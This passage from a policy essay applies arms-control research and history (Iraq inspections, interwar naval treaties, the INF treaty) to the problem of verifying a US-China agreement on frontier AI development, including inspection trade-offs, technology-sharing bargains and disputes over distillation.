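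Keeping track of chips would still limit what a state could do with a secret training method, since even an efficient training run needs hardware. But inspectors couldn't tell how much it limited the state without knowing how efficient the method was.

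## Why states resist inspection, and what could make them comply

Even a state that isn't cheating may refuse inspectors, because they could learn things that help a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this to explain why countries keep paying for arms races. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could have kept the same balance of power for less by cutting their forces together. Coe and Vaynman blame the transparency-security trade-off, which means that a rival must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, doesn't account for why states almost never end that fear by opening every base and factory to their rivals.

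### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can secretly work on a new weapon, and state A wants to stop it. They bargain over a dispute in a series of short periods. In any period, A can stop bargaining and take costly action, such as sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or a military build-up. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A gives it better terms. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal.

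Suppose first that A has only its own satellites and spies. A deal can hold if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a point next period compared with a point now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of work gives B the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a period of work that hasn't yet produced the weapon | To be found |
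| S | What A and B together save by having a deal | 0.5 |
| G | How much better off B is with the weapon than after A catches it | 5 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of work | 0.2 |

The right side is B's expected profit from one period of cheating, and the left side is the reward it expects to lose. A can offer B at most S for good behaviour, because a larger reward would leave A worse off than having no deal. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt or if B gets the weapon, which A then notices. With the example values, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.25 points. The expected loss reaches 0.25 only if A has about a 51% chance of detecting the work in each period.

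This table shows how that figure changes with the size of the prize and the cost of having no deal:

| B's gain from the weapon (G) | Detection needed if S = 0.5 | Detection needed if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 9% |
| 5 | 51% | 20% |
| 6 | 73% | 31% |
| 7 | 95% | 42% |

Advanced AI could raise both G and S. G is large for a government that expects AI to bring decisive power. If that government also expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster, S is large too, and it can accept weaker monitoring. A government that expects decisive power but not disaster is the hardest to satisfy.

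Detection must also be more likely if B can succeed faster. If B's chance of success in each period rises from 10% to 12%, the required chance of detection rises from 51% to 72%. At 15%, even certain detection isn't enough. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough for A to react before much has changed, but very fast AI progress would make that assumption less plausible.

### When B lets inspectors in

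Inspectors raise τ. If they had no other effect, B could always open up far enough to make a deal work, and detection would never have to be perfect. But inspectors may also find targets, recruit officials or discover weaknesses, any of which would help A in a conflict. A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δ × W − k + δ × [λ × N + (1 − λ) × V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what A expects from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection, N is what B expects once it has the weapon, and V is what B expects if the deal collapses before then. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, at 1 point per period forever, or 10 points when δ is 0.9. The left side adds the most A could get by exploiting what its inspectors learned to the most B could get by expelling them and arming. If that sum exceeds 10, no division of the 10 points can satisfy both states.

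To continue the example, suppose that without a deal A expects 7 points and B expects 2.5. A deal would save the remaining 0.5. With the weapon, B would expect 7.5. The condition then holds only if W is no more than about 7.2, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict by about 3% at most. If inspectors can't reach the necessary detection rate without improving A's prospects by more than that, no level of openness works.

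How much inspections reveal depends partly on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian firms to be safer than inspections of military bases or buildings used by a leader's bodyguards. Most American frontier developers are private companies, which should make inspecting them safer. But their data centres hold model weights, which an inspector could copy and take away, unlike the missiles at a military base. Those weights are much of what the inspected state would want to protect.

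### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though Saddam Hussein planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had hidden the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and the office guarded him. The US was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

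American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 invasion. It is doubtful that full inspections would have prevented the invasion. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no evidence of active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes when the US invaded four months later. A government that expects an attack whatever inspectors find has little reason to let them in.

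Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as Allied inspectors had successfully done in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack. If inspectors exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing the promise. A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspection for the same reason, even if it had broken no rule.

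In the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union agreed mostly to limits that satellites could check. The main exception in Coe and Vaynman's study is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were small, mobile and easy to hide. In the early 1980s the US had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their military's secrecy protected bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the new system could miss some violations.

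These cases show that the trade-off can block a deal, but not how often it does. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves, and much of that spending might have happened even if inspections had been harmless.

### Twenty-four technologies and a dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a broader study, examines which technologies are hard to inspect. It covers 24 kinds of weapon and weapon carrier, from early firearms to hypersonic missiles. Each is rated on how easily an observer can distinguish its military and civilian versions, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look reveals many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

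| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Early satellites, long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Nuclear and chemical technology: close inspection of a narrow set of sites |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970, motor vehicles: the "dead zone" |

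Countries have almost never agreed on limits in the dead zone. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Satellites moved into the zone as they improved. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The US said the shuttle was civilian but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might expose sensitive information about other American space systems.

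Long-range rockets became easier to inspect. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were on large, well-known launch pads, so analysts could tell them apart in photographs. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the limits agreed in 1972, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Both probably helped. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is more encouraging for AI, because it means countries can make a technology easier to inspect by building it differently. One example would be using separate data centres for research and inference, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

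Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless expect AI to fall into the dead zone, although this is a forecast because AI wasn't one of the 24 technologies. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to know whether it was military, and that access could expose everything else built on the same algorithms. They advise regulating what countries do with AI instead, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, likewise argues that methods for counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology.

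A rule against secret development could avoid part of this problem by applying to models whatever their purpose. If countries had to declare every large training run, civilian or military, inspectors would only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, which Harack and colleagues expect to be possible after a few years of serious effort. Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide and slow to build, but it also does many kinds of work and holds many people's secrets. Declared data centres therefore seem to fall into the same category as warships and aircraft, for which restricted inspections have worked. Small groups of chips, new algorithms and copied weights remain in the dead zone.

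### Safer ways to inspect

The 1987 sensor worked because inspectors could use it to check only one thing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also limited what inspectors could see. They could closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but not military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases could have given the US a list of targets and that Iran would probably have refused a deal that required it.

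For AI, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* likewise recommends checking only a narrow set of claims. An essay in Lawfare and Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, both favour cryptographic proofs, so the idea has support in the US and China. These methods could greatly reduce the risk of theft. But they can't hide where a data centre is or how many chips it holds, which is what a state planning an attack would want to know.

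Rivals could also build the monitoring equipment together, so that neither has to trust a device from the other. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work can leak sensitive knowledge and that one partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the equipment. China already worries about backdoors in American chips, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. It would therefore find it hard to accept a system that relied on security features inside Nvidia's chips, however well the system worked. Simple parts like Cankaya's optical splitters would be safer to build together.

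A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and telling A only whether B was complying. Both states would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows how that trust can fail. Like a national regulator, an AI inspectorate would also struggle to find experts who don't depend on the companies.

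### Sharing technology with a rival that holds back

Making inspection safer removes one reason to refuse it, but a country that is behind may still want something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research. In their model, each discovery is useful and might also turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain, whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race starts again.

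When the everyday benefits of AI are small, a distant laggard gives up easily. When those benefits are larger and the final prize is valuable, a deal may require a moderate gap between leader and laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

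Paying a lagging state to stay out of the AI race can fail even when sharing technology with it would work. Under a cash deal, the technology gap keeps growing until the leader can stop paying without risking a race. The lagging state foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the lagging state close enough to the leader to threaten a return to the race.

The bargain can hold even if the leader can't see any of the laggard's research, for example if the final breakthrough is probably a long way off. The laggard then faces years of costs and accidents for a small chance of winning. A distant breakthrough looked more likely in 2022 than it does now. If both governments expect the breakthrough within a year or two, secret research becomes much more tempting.

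Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world example. By the end of 1966, the US and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return for forgoing them. The final text of 1968 promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. The bargain attracted members, though some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb. This risk is probably greater with AI, because many methods that make a model better at ordinary work also make it better at AI research.

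### What happens to a great power that cheats

In both models, the penalty for cheating is the end of the deal. That penalty works if the other side can still respond. In the first example, the chance of detection is 51% per period, and a state that kept cheating until it succeeded or was caught would succeed 18% of the time. If success brought permanent dominance, the rival could not punish the cheater afterwards.

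Formal punishment is unlikely, since the US and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Disputes over violations tend instead to follow the pattern of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, American protests and sanctions had little effect, and the US left the treaty in 2019. A process that takes five years is far too slow for AI. An accuser may also hesitate to publish its evidence, because the cheater could learn how its rival detected the violation and hide the next one better.

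A state can act faster by withdrawing something it controls. The US could suspend deliveries of advanced chips to China, and China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, as it did in 2025. But the US already withholds its best chips, and a country can't threaten a penalty it has already imposed. It would first have to relax the controls in return for inspections, so that China had something to lose. The Fudan analysis suggests that even this could be difficult. It criticizes American officials for blaming uncertainty over chip sales on hesitant Chinese buyers and playing down the effect of American licensing conditions and security reviews.

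Penalties milder than ending the agreement would also help. If ending it were the only penalty, a government might ignore minor violations to preserve the agreement. If the focused investigation that Baker and colleagues suggest didn't settle the matter, the next step could be to pause chip deliveries before ending the agreement.

### The United States and China

None of this matters unless both governments want a deal. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) points out that it took the Cuban missile crisis to convince Cold War leaders of the danger of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable has happened since. He adds that a government which seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other disputes. His reasoning about nuclear weapons also applies to AI. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed many people but killed no one, so they probably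 fall well short of the kind of crisis he describes.

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US and China also each regard the other as the main obstacle to AI safety. NIPP argues that China knows it is behind in leading models and chips, and would therefore gain by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. This is a good argument against a slowdown that the US couldn't verify, but a weaker one against mutual inspection, which would help the US find out whether China was speeding up. Coe and Vaynman found that the US wanted inspections in the Cold War partly because its own society was already easy to observe. The same may be true now, since American companies tell investors, reporters and regulators a lot about their plans.

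China might fear inspection because of what the United States would learn from it. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommend even dialogue because it gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to say as little as possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a more modest exchange of selected information on new threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities. This would reveal less, but it wouldn't show whether either country had a secret project.

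American officials also have fears about openness, mainly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The method is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. A White House memorandum alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly from China. Then, on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of the same thing, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. China Daily's August editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accused the US of itself distilling Chinese models.

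It isn't clear how much distillation has helped China. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Stafford and Trager's bargain becomes harder to strike, because China is already getting some of the leader's technology without holding back in return.

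The accusations are a poor argument against narrow inspections, because distillation takes a great many answers from a model, while an inspector in a sealed room might send out only a pass or a fail. They are a stronger argument against plans that would give thousands of outside researchers access to unreleased models. An American president who has accused Chinese companies of theft will also find it politically hard to invite Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The distrust extends to finished products. Shortly before a November internet conference in China, the US ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). But Lim and Kok report that 12 days after the accusations, the two governments agreed to continue discussing AI safety.

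Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest turning broad safety goals into specific claims that each side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the countries could develop tools that both trust. The paper appeared on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is not binding, and Shih and colleagues say that workable arrangements still need research, testing and the involvement of officials and industry. Its main value may be practical, since Soviet and American leaders could accept inspections in 1987 partly because methods already existed for checking one missile without exposing the others.

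Even willing governments would have to decide who was in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no clear lead agency for the AI talks and expects worries about access, verification and relative advantage to complicate them. A trial inspection at one civilian data centre in each country, with no military work on the site, would be a manageable start. Each government could find out what the other's inspectors learned before letting them into more valuable sites.
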